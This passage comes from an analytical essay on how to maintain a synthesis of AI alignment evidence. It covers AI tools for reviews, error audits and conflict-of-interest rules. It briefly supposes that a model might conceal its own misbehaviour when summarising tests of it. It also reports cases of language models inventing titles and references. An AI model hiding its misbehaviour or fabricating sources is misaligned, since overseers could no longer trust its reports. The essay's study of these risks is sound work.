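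| Stanford Encyclopedia | Commissions a new author if the old one does not revise | A signed, widely read entry | Late authors and volunteer referees |

None of the three schedules is fast enough for alignment. If claims have a half-life of one year, the earlier formula implies that on average about 80% of them would be stale in a synthesis updated every seven years, and 66% in one updated every four. Even yearly updates would leave more than a quarter stale.

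The Particle Data Group's division of labour would also work on a faster schedule. A contributor who handles one topic can finish in a few weeks, and a coordinator can step in when someone is late. Sending each draft entry to the researchers who did the study takes one email and catches mistakes that an outsider would miss. A synthesis of alignment research could repeat these steps every three months for its fast-moving topics, if it had enough overseers.

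Two of the group's rules would have to change. It admits only results accepted by a journal, which would shut out most alignment research. Curators could instead require a stated uncertainty, the exact model version and enough material for someone else to repeat the test. The group also prefers review authors with permanent posts, since it expects them to stay for several editions. Alignment has few such people, so shorter commitments with a named successor would probably be more realistic.

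A new synthesis could copy the encyclopedia's archived editions and its agreement about what happens when an author stops. Authors find it easier to accept replacement if they agreed to the terms at the start. The synthesis could also publish comments and answers, as the IPCC does, so that readers can see which objections the authors rejected and why. With 40 questions, it would presumably attract far fewer comments than the IPCC's tens of thousands, which would be too many for a small team to handle.

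### The case against government approval

Governments that have approved a summary line by line cannot easily disown it later. This helps in climate negotiations, where a delegate might otherwise dismiss an inconvenient finding as the opinion of some scientists. Authors also have the right to refuse inaccurate changes, which limits the damage governments can do to the summary.

But delegates can also remove accurate sentences. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the 2014 mitigation report, wrote afterwards that delegates had removed almost 75% of the text on that subject from the summary. They would approve only what made no government uncomfortable. All of the removed text stayed in the chapter, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

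An alignment synthesis would face similar pressure over any comparison of companies or claim that a widely used safeguard does not work. Governments have national AI companies to protect, and some use the same systems. Approval would also take time that the field doesn't have.

Governments and AI companies could still comment in public, as long as the curators decided what to print. The International AI Safety Report already works roughly this way, with a panel of government nominees who advise while the writers keep control of the text. The Particle Data Group treats the physicists whose results it lists in much the same way. A government or company that thinks an entry is wrong should be able to send evidence and get a published answer, but not veto its wording.

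## Can AI systems do the upkeep, and how can their errors be caught?

On the schedule suggested earlier, a synthesis of 40 alignment questions would need 65 revisions a year, which is more than one person could manage. AI could do much of this work. In medical tests published in 2025, AI systems screened records and extracted data about as accurately as people or more so, and much faster. They have been less reliable at judging research. In two alignment projects, they also seem to have produced text faster than anyone checked it.

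Most of these tests used models that are now one to three years old. Current models are probably better, but nobody seems to have published comparable error rates for them, or for any model working on alignment papers.

### Search and screening

Medical reviewers usually search databases with long queries that combine dozens of terms. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2025) repeated two earlier studies that had disagreed about how well language models write such queries, and found that the quality varied a lot with the model and the wording of the request. Query quality matters less in alignment, where an AI agent could read every new preprint and forum post instead of relying on a query, though curators would still have to tell it where to look.

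Screening is easier to measure, but plain accuracy is misleading when few records are eligible. If 20 of 1,000 records are eligible, a program that rejects everything is 98% accurate. An early test, *Can large language models replace humans in the systematic review process?* (2023), found that OpenAI's GPT-4 was about as accurate as people on most tasks, but its scores fell after correction for chance agreement and for the small number of eligible records. Researchers therefore report sensitivity, the share of eligible records that a screener keeps, and specificity, the share of ineligible ones that it rejects.

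Small changes in a model's instructions can have a large effect on screening. *Development of Prompt Templates for Large Language Model–Driven Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Cao, Sang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' decisions with those in ten published reviews. The model kept only 49% of the eligible abstracts with a simple prompt, but 97.7% with a carefully developed one, while still rejecting 85.2% of the ineligible ones. A curator who publishes the model's name but not the prompt therefore omits a detail that can determine whether about half the eligible studies are lost.

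### Twelve Cochrane reviews in two days

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reports the most ambitious test so far. It evaluated otto-SR, a system that uses OpenAI models to carry out most of a systematic review. In screening, otto-SR had a sensitivity of 96.7%, against 81.7% for pairs of human reviewers, and both had a specificity of about 98%. At those rates, if a search on an alignment topic returned 2,000 records, 100 of them eligible, otto-SR would miss about three eligible studies and a pair of human reviewers would miss about 18. Each would also include around 40 ineligible studies.

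The team then used otto-SR to reproduce and update all 12 reviews in an issue of Cochrane reviews. This took two days, and the team estimated that the same work would normally take about 12 work-years. In the typical review, otto-SR wrongly excluded no eligible studies and found two that the original authors had probably missed. With the additional evidence, results in two reviews became statistically significant and a result in one review lost significance.

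At that speed, one copy of the system could update the whole Cochrane Library in a little over four years, compared with nearly 90 years at Cochrane's 2025 rate. But someone would still have to read and approve the results, and Cochrane's editors already had a backlog.

Results in alignment would probably be worse. Cochrane reviewers had already chosen the questions and decided which studies would count, which is a large part of the intellectual work. Reports of medical trials also follow a fairly standard format, while an alignment result may be in a forum post with no methods section. In addition, otto-SR's developers evaluated it themselves, so an independent test would be more informative than another one from the same team.

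### Extraction

In the otto-SR study, the system extracted 93.1% of data items correctly, and the human reviewers 79.7%. *Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Data Extraction With a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap in a separate trial, which compared two methods within six reviews already under way. In one method, a version of Claude extracted the data and a person checked them, while in the other, people did both jobs. The AI-assisted teams got 9.0% of items wrong and the human teams 11.0%. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%. AI assistance saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

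The comparison is useful partly because it shows how many mistakes careful people make. A synthesis with a 3% error rate would look quite good next to these teams' work, though it would look bad if we assumed that people made no mistakes.

When extracting results from alignment papers, an AI can also copy a number correctly but attach it to the wrong measure. Abdulhai and colleagues compared deceptive regret and belief misalignment, measures of deception that can move in opposite directions after the same honest remark. An entry that recorded a fall in "deception" without naming the measure could therefore mislead even if every number in it were correct.

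### Appraisal

AI has done worse at judging how far to trust a study. *Exploring the Potential of Claude 2 for Risk of Bias Assessment* (Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 100 trials that Cochrane authors had already rated for risk of bias. Claude 2's overall rating matched theirs for only 41 of the trials. The kappa was 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

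Claude 2 dates from 2023, so the result is probably out of date. People don't agree much either. When Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020) had four experienced reviewers apply the same Cochrane tool to the same trials, their agreement on the overall rating was low (kappa 0.16). It is hard to measure how often an AI is wrong when experts disagree on the right answer.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) encountered this problem with alignment research in *TASTE*, which tested whether AI models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four people scored each proposal, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

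At first the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement was 68% on judgements they still felt strongly about after the discussion. For the final test, the team used only judgements of this kind in which the two scores also differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. The team estimates that another expert would agree with these judgements 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Nearly all the other models scored within the range that guessing could produce.

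Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

Baig and colleagues found two biases that would also worry a curator. Models' estimates of which proposal would win shifted by up to 25 percentage points when the team swapped the proposals' order. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. This implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. When the team removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

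The comparison between models and people is imperfect. Each researcher had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, while the models had no discussion stage. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either had enough resources to give a considered opinion. The 77% also covers only pairs on which at least one researcher had a strong opinion, so it makes expert judgement look more reliable than it usually is.

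AI judgement looks better on a second benchmark, *TasteVal* (2026), in which Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments for eight open-ended AI research tasks and a fixed coding agent ran them. It used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task. But it could see the results of each experiment before choosing the next, and the researchers could measure how well it had done. TASTE provides no such results, and its only standard is what ten people preferred.

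Appraising a finished study falls between the two. A curator needs to know whether the study had a control group, which version of the model it used and whether the conclusion matches the results. Most of these questions have answers in the paper, and an AI can quote the passage that supports its answer. Deciding whether a missing control is serious enough to discount the result takes the sort of judgement that TASTE measures. TASTE is therefore weak evidence about appraisal as a whole, but a good reason not to let a model give studies an overall grade. *Grant Proposal*, a plan for a public benchmark of AI research evaluation, said that detailed evidence comparing AI's reasoning with experts' was lacking. For finished alignment studies, it still seems to be.

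### Writing the conclusions

AI can also introduce errors when it summarises good data. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. The models often turned a finding about the people in one study into a claim about people in general. The odds of such an overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high as in summaries by human experts. Asking the models to be accurate made them overgeneralise more.

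Overgeneralizing is a particular danger in summaries of alignment research, where "reduced fabrication in two Llama models" can easily become "reduces deception". A curator could let an AI draft the summary, but should require every conclusion to name the models and the measure, and should check each conclusion against the table of results before publishing.

Models also invent references, most often on less familiar subjects. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write short literature reviews on three mental disorders, checked all 176 references, and found that about a fifth were fabricated. The rate was 6% for major depression, which has a very large literature, and nearly 30% for binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder. The alignment literature is far smaller than the literature on any of these disorders. A system that opens each source before citing it should do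 much better, but someone has to make sure that it opens them.

### What Cochrane and its partners expect

Cochrane has agreed a joint position on AI with three organisations that set standards for reviews in other fields: the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. Broadly, its four expectations are that authors remain responsible for the whole review, whatever tools they use; that they can use AI if they can show it won't compromise the review's methods; that they supervise it; and that they report any use in which it makes or suggests a judgement.

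Cochrane has added a subheading to its reviews where authors disclose their use of AI. It also supports RAISE, a set of guidance on responsible AI use. The fourth version of RAISE came out in March 2026 and has clearer advice on deciding whether a tool suits a job.

Under the guidance, authors should show that a tool is good enough, which few of them could do alone. Cochrane is therefore testing AI tools in reviews already under way, in a study called CESAR, and expected the first findings by the end of 2026. The study is adaptive, so the team can change which tools it tests as it goes on. This suits AI better than a single trial, whose results would probably cover models that nobody used any more.

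Expecting human supervision is sensible, but the term is vague, since it could mean reading every source or glancing at a finished page. Maintainers of a synthesis of alignment research would need to report exactly what people check and how often they find mistakes, as two recent projects show.

### An AI-written wiki

The Longterm Wiki was an experiment by Ozzie Gooen, who ran the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), a small nonprofit that built forecasting tools. Claude wrote most of its 680 or so pages, which covered AI risks, safety research, organisations and laws. A basic page cost $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. Gooen warned readers that a percentage or letter grade without a citation might well be Claude's guess, and many pages carried a flag saying they were at high risk of fabrication.

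Readers can't tell from a warning on a whole page which sentences to distrust, so they have to check every claim, and the page saves them little work. Regenerating all 680 pages would cost about $2,000 to $4,000 at the basic price, but checking them for just one hour each would take a person 680 hours, nearly as long as Shah spent on his newsletter in its first year.

The wiki also had an ambitious update schedule, with some pages due for revision every week and many others every three or six weeks. By February 2026, dozens were overdue. The page comparing alignment research agendas was due every three weeks but hadn't been updated for 47 days. One page on the misuse of AI was due monthly but hadn't been updated for a year. Under the retirement rule suggested earlier, both pages would already have been marked as out of date.

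Nobody has maintained the wiki since May 2026. That year Gooen put QURI into maintenance mode and joined Google DeepMind to work on AI safety. His announcement lists two tools that will close and others that will keep running, with enough money for at least four years of basic upkeep. It doesn't mention the wiki, and it is unclear why work on it stopped. Readers have no notice that the wiki is unmaintained. AI had removed most of the work of writing it, but the project still depended on one person.

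### Invented titles in the Shallow Review

The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* relied on people much more. One team member said that the team had written the review entirely themselves and had described separately how they used language models. Yet the review contained the three invented titles that AE Studio complained about, which sounded plausible because they combined themes from the group's real work. The section on AE Studio also cited a critique that seems not to exist, with "example-critique" in its web address. Apparently, a language model had filled in a template and nobody had replaced the placeholder.

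The AE Studio commenter supplied the group's real outputs and wondered how many other sections had the same problem. The team had promised to add any corrections readers sent, but it is unclear whether they corrected this section or whether anyone checked the rest of the roughly 800 links. A reader who downloaded the spreadsheet before any correction would still have the invented titles.

Only someone who knew the work noticed these errors. That is a poor way to estimate how common such errors are, since most groups probably never read their own entry closely. A short program that opened every link and compared the title on the page with the title in the list would have caught all four mistakes before publication.

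### Designing an audit

Curators need to match the check to the kind of error, because people are slow and programs can only catch simple mistakes.

| Error | Check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Invented title or dead link | A program opens the link and compares titles | Every entry, every cycle |
| Invented quotation or number | A program looks for it in a saved copy of the source | Every entry, when it changes |
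| Correct number, wrong meaning | A person reads the source | A random sample each cycle |
| Missed study | A person searches independently | A few topics each cycle |
| Overstated conclusion | Two people compare it with the results | Every conclusion, before publication |

All of these checks rely on a provenance record for each claim. The record should give the source and its version, the passage that supports the claim, the model and prompt that produced the entry, and the name of anyone who has checked it. If the claim is a model's own estimate, as many of the grades in the Longterm Wiki were, the record should mark it as unsourced.

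The curators should also publish every past version, along with the code and prompts. If they later discover that a prompt made a model miss half the eligible studies, they can find every page that used that prompt. A corrections log should list each error, when it entered, who found it and which conclusions it affected. People who have copied the data can then fix their own copies.

The licence should let anyone copy and continue the whole synthesis, including the code and the provenance records. A volunteer's copy kept the National Guideline Clearinghouse's records available. Without the provenance records, a successor couldn't tell which parts of the AI-written text people had checked.

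### How many errors remain

Each cycle, people should recheck a random sample of entries against their sources and publish the error rate. If they instead choose entries that look suspicious, they will find more errors but won't learn how many there are in the rest.

Suppose they check 200 entries and find six errors. The estimated error rate, *p*, is 6/200, or 3%. For a sample of *n* entries, the Wilson formula, which works well for rare events, gives a 95% interval of:

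(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Here the interval is 1.4% to 6.4%. In a synthesis with 5,000 entries, about 150 would be wrong, though the number could plausibly be from 70 to 320. Even a sample with no errors would be consistent with a true error rate of almost 2%.

A sample of 200 is too small to show whether quality is changing from one cycle to the next. If the next sample contained 12 errors instead of six, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if the curators combined four quarterly samples and found 24 errors in 800 entries, the interval would narrow to between 2.0% and 4.4%. Checking 800 entries at ten minutes each would take about 130 hours a year, which is manageable even for a small team.

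Auditors miss errors too, especially after 50 correct entries in a row. The curators can measure how often by planting false entries in the auditors' copy, never in the published one. If the auditors find 16 of 20 planted errors, they are catching about 80% of errors, so a measured error rate of 3% implies a true rate of nearly 4%.

Checking a sample of entries cannot reveal studies that the synthesis left out, and checking a sample of rejected records doesn't help much either. If an AI rejects 5,000 records, ten of them wrongly, a random sample of 200 rejections has about a two-in-three chance of containing none of the ten.

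An independent search works better. Suppose the AI found 80 studies on a topic, and a person who had not seen its list found 50, including 40 that the AI had found. The AI found 80% of the person's studies, so if the two searches were unrelated, there would be about 100 studies in total and the AI would have missed about 20. In practice, both would tend to miss the same obscure forum posts, so the true number of missing studies would probably be higher.

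Curators should also decide in advance what error rate is too high. For example, they could stop adding topics and spend the time on corrections whenever the combined rate for the past year is above 5%. Otherwise, a team under pressure to cover more topics could publish a high error rate every quarter and change nothing.

### Using a company's model to judge the company

Much of the evidence in an alignment synthesis concerns the companies that make the best AI models. If the curators use Claude to summarise a study of Claude, Anthropic has trained both the model being tested and the model describing the result. The summary could be biased even if the company didn't intend it, because a model might have absorbed its developer's way of describing its own safety work. And if a model were inclined to hide its own misbehaviour, its summary of tests for that misbehaviour would be unreliable.

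The best evidence of a similar bias comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), which found that models such as GPT-4 rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Favouring their own text is different from favouring their developer, and it is unclear how common the latter is.

TASTE shows how hard it can be for an outsider to rule out favouritism. Anthropic employees and a fellow on an Anthropic programme designed it, a Claude model wrote the proposals, and another Anthropic model scored highest. Nothing suggests favouritism occurred, and Anthropic's Opus 5 scored near chance. But the data are available only to AI safety researchers who request them, which makes the results harder to check. There are good reasons for this restriction, since future models could otherwise learn from the test.

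A curator can reduce the problem by using models from several developers. One company's model could draft entries about another company, a third company's model could check them, and a person could settle any disagreement. At least one of the models should have downloadable weights and run on the curators' own computers, so that no company can change or withdraw it between updates.

Curators can also test for bias directly. They could take 50 descriptions of studies, swap the names of the companies and models, and see whether the AI's appraisals change. If Claude rated a result more favorably when it carried Anthropic's name, the curators could publish that finding and would have a reason to stop using Claude for entries on Anthropic's work.

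Models from different companies are less independent than they look, because they learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had made them. So the auditors' random sample has to include entries on which every model agreed. Rules about who employs the human curators address a separate problem, since someone who works for Anthropic could approve a summary that flatters the company, whichever model wrote it.

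## What conflict-of-interest rules would a synthesis of alignment evidence need?

Cochrane does not let a drug company's employees write reviews of that company's drugs. No alignment synthesis seems to have a similar rule, although many of the people who know the evidence best work for AI companies, own shares in them, or depend on the few foundations that fund most independent research. Medicine is a useful guide because its researchers have measured how reviews with conflicts of interest differ from others.

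### What happens to medical reviews

In Cochrane's *Financial conflicts of interests and results, conclusions, and quality of systematic reviews*, Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) gathered ten studies that compared systematic reviews with and without ties to drug or device companies. The studies covered 1,010 reviews, nearly all of them about drugs. In the seven studies that compared conclusions, which covered 411 reviews, those with ties were 1.98 times as likely to favour the treatment (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 3.11).

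The results themselves did not clearly differ. In one study of 124 reviews, those with conflicts were slightly less likely to report a statistically favourable result, but the difference could easily have been chance. A matched comparison of 14 reviews found similar treatment effects in both groups. Authors with conflicts may therefore have described similar results more generously, though two studies are too few to be sure. If they did, checking the numbers in a synthesis would not reveal the bias, and someone independent would also have to check the conclusions.

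The gap was much wider for antidepressants. *Meta-analyses with industry involvement are massively published and report no caveats* (Ebrahim et al., 2016) examined 185 meta-analyses, which are reviews that pool results statistically. Employees of the drug's manufacturer helped write 54 of them. Only one of the 54 (2%) included a negative statement about the drug in its abstract's conclusion, compared with 57 of the other 131 (44%). Most of those 131 also had some link to industry, so having an employee as an author seems to matter more than a looser tie.

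The difference is smaller in advisory documents. *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, which also covers committee reports and opinion pieces, found that documents with conflicts of interest were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device as those without.

None of this shows that the conflicts caused the favourable conclusions. Eight of the ten studies that Hansen and colleagues gathered had a high risk of bias, mainly because the two groups of reviews could differ in other ways. Companies may sponsor reviews of drugs that already look promising, or hire researchers who already think well of them. Two studies that compared closely matched reviews found the same pattern, which makes the choice of drugs a less likely explanation, but not the choice of researchers. Ebrahim and colleagues counted negative statements without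 judging whether they were justified. No study tested whether a review becomes more accurate when its authors have no conflicts.

The direction of bias is also harder to predict in alignment research than in medicine. A drug company nearly always gains from a favourable review of its drug. An AI company gains from a finding that its safeguards work, but a nonprofit that raises money by warning about AI may gain from a finding that they fail. Rules for an alignment synthesis have to cover both kinds of interest.

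### Cochrane's rules

Cochrane has one policy for its organisation and another for its publications. Under Cochrane's *Conflict of interest policy* (2025), nobody on its boards or in its groups may work for a drug or device company. The groups may not take money from commercial sources with a financial interest in topics the Cochrane Library covers. Staff and core volunteers publish a declaration every year. Governing Board members must declare interests from the past ten years, and Editorial Board members and group staff must declare those from the past 36 months.

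Macbeth, Webster and colleagues (2020) set out the rules for authors in *Cochrane Conflict of Interest Policy for Cochrane Library Content*. Cochrane simplified the paperwork in 2025 but kept the rules, which have applied to all new submissions since that October:

- No company with a financial interest in the topic can fund or produce the review.
- Nobody can be an author if they work for such a company, or did so in the 36 months before the team registered the review. Owners and part-owners cannot be authors either, nor can anyone who holds or has applied for a relevant patent.
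- The first and last authors, and at least two-thirds of the whole team, must have had no relevant financial conflicts over the same period.
- The rest of the team may have lesser conflicts, such as consultancy fees, paid travel, shares or research money from a company.
- Every author declares all financial interests, however small, and relevant non-financial ones, such as opinions they have published.

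A payment from a company counts as a conflict of interest even if it was for unrelated work. Authors may review a topic on which they have done a study, but they cannot set the inclusion criteria, decide whether their own study qualifies, extract its data or rate it.

Cochrane used to require only a majority of a review's authors to be free of conflicts, until a Cochrane recommendations paper proposed raising the threshold to two-thirds. It is less strict about charities and governments, which can fund reviews as long as they do not interfere. In a survey Cochrane (2019) ran before the change, 67% of respondents wanted it to treat payments from non-profits like payments from companies. Under the policy, editors should instead raise concerns about a non-profit's influence case by case.

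Cochrane's *Why our evidence is trusted* says that the organisation has never accepted commercial funding. However, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support* counted one Cochrane review with industry support, perhaps because a company had supported the review's authors rather than Cochrane.

### Conflict and bias at the climate panel

IPCC (2024) distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias, a distinction that is useful for alignment. A person has a conflict of interest if they could secure "a direct and material gain" from a report's conclusions, and a bias if they hold a strong view on the subject. A scientist who expects severe climate damage, and would gain nothing from a report that supported this view, has a bias but no conflict. Someone with a conflict normally has to sell the interest or withdraw from the decision. The panel handles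 bias by choosing authors who disagree with one another.

The distinction came from the InterAcademy Council's review after the glacier error. According to an IPCC background paper, the council suggested that the panel look at the US National Research Council's rules.

Alignment researchers disagree strongly about whether current methods could ever control an AI much more capable than people. Excluding everyone with a firm opinion would remove most of the experts, but a team whose members all agreed would not be very credible. Cochrane makes a similar point about medicine in *Cochrane's plans to update its COI policy*. Readers might be sceptical if all of a review's authors had published widely on the treatment, but a team without specialists could miss important implications.

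The IPCC is more lenient than Cochrane in other ways. It counts only current interests, so someone who left an oil company last week and has sold their shares would have no conflict. Current interests include a pending job application but not the possibility of applying later. The panel can also keep an author whose conflict can't be resolved, if the author's contribution is unique and the panel can manage the conflict. It must then publish the conflict and its reasons for keeping the author. Otherwise the declarations are confidential, and the secretariat destroys them five years after the assessment cycle ends.

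In *Patent-holders on expert committees*, Thorstensen found patent holders on IPCC writing teams, mostly those covering infrastructure, industry and transport. Cochrane would bar them from writing about a technology on which they held a patent. It is unclear whether any of them influenced the IPCC's text, and readers cannot look up what they declared.

### Who is tied to whom in alignment

AI companies produce part of the evidence about their own models, but their share of the conference literature is fairly small. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted about 2,300 AI safety papers between 2019 and the middle of 2026. Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of them, OpenAI researchers on 74 and Anthropic researchers on 51, which is about a tenth if none of the papers overlap. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies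 funded a similar share of AI papers in general, about 10% of those at top conferences.

But companies publish much of their safety work elsewhere. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* says that OpenAI puts a large amount of its safety work in its system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. Some important topics also hardly appear at the conferences. Only 34 of the 2,300 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, and nine about control, which means getting useful work safely from an AI that may be trying to cause harm. A curator working on either topic would have to rely more on forum posts and companies' own reports.

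Companies are probably also the field's largest employers. The *Shallow review* guesses that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at the companies, work on just one broad approach, improving models' behaviour through repeated training. So a young academic who rates a company's study may be hoping to work there, and a former employee may still own shares in it. Anthropic's seven founders each held a little over 1.8% of the company in early 2026. They have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have pledged to donate shares, so people whose fortunes came from one AI company could soon fund much of the research on whether AI is safe.

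Most of the philanthropic money currently comes from Coefficient Giving. It gave roughly $400 million to AI safety in 2025, about 70% of the total from the main foundations and funds, although these figures are estimates and may count some money twice. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers under its old name, Open Philanthropy. The next most common philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten.

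Coefficient Giving also funds some of the research that the 2025 *Shallow review* covers. Nothing suggests that this changed an entry, but the team was in the awkward position of describing work that its own funder had paid for.

Non-profit money can come indirectly from companies. FAR.AI, a safety research group, announced more than $30 million in funding commitments in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its main supporters include Coefficient Giving and the AI Safety Fund, which gets support from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns roughly a quarter of OpenAI and planned to give away $1 billion in 2026, perhaps a quarter of it for AI safety. Cochrane doesn't count a foundation as a non-profit if a company provides all its money and controls how it is spent. The OpenAI Foundation might therefore qualify as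 an ordinary non-profit, although its wealth rises and falls with OpenAI's value.

Curators also move between these organisations. Shah was working at DeepMind before the Alignment Newsletter ended, and Gooen joined DeepMind in 2026. The *Shallow review* lists Dan Hendrycks, who co-writes the *AI Safety Newsletter*, as an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. It also lists Holden Karnofsky at Anthropic. He helped found GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Coefficient Giving grew.

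Personal ties are harder to record. According to the *Shallow review*'s *Methodology* page, the team asked "10 friends in AI safety" to review the draft, then asked 50 researchers to check it, focusing on their areas of expertise. This is a sensible way to find missing papers, and it does little harm in a review that mostly lists work. If the review had also rated the work, the same people would have been commenting on ratings of their own research.

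It should still be possible to find independent curators. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Most of the others presumably came from university researchers outside the established safety community. Some of these researchers will have ties that a search of their papers cannot detect, and few will know much about control. But they far outnumber the people who have curated alignment research so far.

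### Testing the two-thirds rule

Suppose six people want to review whether honesty training reduces deception. Two work for AI companies, one has a grant from the field's main funder, and three are academics with no relevant ties.

Under Cochrane's rules, the team fails because the two employees cannot be authors. To see the effect of the two-thirds rule alone, suppose instead that employment were a lesser conflict that a minority of authors may have.

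| Team | Only employment counts | Grants count too |
|---|---|---|
| All six people | 4 of 6 free of conflicts: passes | 3 of 6 free: fails |
| Without the two employees | 4 of 4 free: passes | 3 of 4 free: passes |

The first and last authors would also have to be free of conflicts. The full team passes only if grants don't count as conflicts, and then by the narrowest possible margin. Without the employees, it passes either way. But if grants count and one of the academics turned out to have a similar grant, only two of the four would be free and the team would fail.

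If Coefficient Giving paid for the synthesis itself, counting every grant would mean that no team of salaried curators could pass, because they would all depend on the main funder. Under Cochrane's rule on indirect payments, authors must declare money that a company pays to their employer, but it isn't a conflict if they have no control over it. An alignment synthesis could treat its staff's salaries the same way and count only grants for a curator's own research. The funder could still put pressure on the organisation as a whole, so the synthesis would also need to limit how much of its budget comes from any one funder.

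### Would this exclude the people who know most?

Company researchers know things they may not have published, such as how many training runs failed before one worked, or whether a safeguard held up once customers used it. A team without them could misread a study in ways that an insider would notice at once. IAP, an international network of science academies, argues more generally in its policy that the most competent people in a field often hold positions that look like conflicts but bring "much needed insights and expertise" to a panel. IAP concluded that it could not adopt rigid rules.

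This is a good reason to ask company researchers for information, but they can provide it without deciding what goes into the synthesis. They could send data, check the entries on their own studies, as physicists do for the Particle Data Group, and comment publicly under their own names. Curators without ties to the companies would decide which studies to include, how to rate them and what to conclude.

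SUPPORT Summaries' *Conflicts of interest* describes a similar arrangement for summaries of health research. People who send feedback do not have to declare their interests, but the summaries' authors make the final decisions. Alignment curators should at least ask commenters to name their employer. This would still be looser than Cochrane's policy, under which employees of an interested company cannot be peer reviewers, but publishing the comments and the curators' answers should make up for some of the difference.

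Companies could still send only the details that make them look good, so curators should not raise a rating because of anything they cannot publish. They will sometimes misjudge a result that an insider would have judged correctly, but outsiders can find and correct a mistake more easily when the rating is based on published evidence than when it is based on a private assurance.

For a topic with very few outside experts, the curators could use part of the IPCC's exception. They would name a company researcher as an adviser and publish their reasons, but the adviser would have no vote on inclusion or ratings.

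### Draft rules

In the table, "AI company" means any company that develops models of the kind under review, including competitors of the company whose study is being assessed. A Google employee has an interest in how a synthesis rates Anthropic's work, just as an Anthropic employee does.

| Tie | What it prevents | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Job at an AI company | Any part in selecting or rating studies, or writing conclusions | During the job and for 36 months afterwards |
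| Shares or options in an AI company | The same | Until sold |
| Fees, travel, research money or free computing from an AI company | Leading a topic; the person also counts as having a conflict under the two-thirds rule | 36 months |
| Application for a job at an AI company | Work on any topic that covers AI companies' models | From the application until the person withdraws it or the company rejects it |
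| Research grant, held or applied for, from a funder behind at least a quarter of the studies on a topic | Leading that topic; counts under the two-thirds rule | Until 12 months after the grant ends |
| Own study, or one by a partner, close friend, manager or recent co-author | Deciding whether to include that study, extracting its data or rating it | 36 months for co-authors; otherwise as long as the tie lasts |
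| Strong public position on the question | Nothing, but the person declares it and the editor adds someone who disagrees | No limit |

The rule on shares is stricter than Cochrane's, which allows a minority of authors to own them. An early employee's shares in an AI company may be worth more than the employee could earn in the rest of their career, so declaring the shares isn't enough. Diversified funds should be exempt, as they are on the IPCC's form, since almost anyone with a pension owns a little of Google and Microsoft.

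Three years is a long cooling-off period in this field. Someone who left a company in late 2023 would have missed several generations of its models by the time they could work on the synthesis. With a 12-month period, people's knowledge would be more recent, but many would still have friends and former managers at the company. It seems safer to start with Cochrane's 36 months and shorten the period if good candidates are hard to find.

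A curator who accepts a job at an AI company should stop working on the synthesis that day, not the day the new job starts. A colleague should then recheck every rating the curator gave to an AI company's work in the previous six months. Banning curators from ever working at an AI company would be unfair, and few good people would agree to it.

These rules would have stopped Shah from curating once he joined DeepMind, and would bar Hendrycks from leading a topic while advising xAI. That is a drawback, because so few people in the field have shown that they can do this work. Both could still comment, and anyone could copy the synthesis and publish a version with their own ratings.

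Strong opinions should not disqualify anyone, but the editor needs to know about them. Suppose a curator has argued for years that a training method is useless. The editor could pair them with someone who uses the method, and publish both ratings if they cannot agree. Someone who invented the method should not lead the topic, even if they have no money in it, because their reputation may depend on the method.

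The synthesis itself should accept no funding from AI companies, their industry bodies, or foundations with most of their wealth in one AI company, such as the OpenAI Foundation. Donors with large holdings in Anthropic could give after selling their shares.

No other funder should provide more than half the budget after the first three years. A limit of one-third would give more protection, but Coefficient Giving provides so much of the field's money that a new project might have to refuse funds it could not replace. The grant agreements should be public and should bar the funder from seeing ratings before other readers do or withdrawing money because of them.

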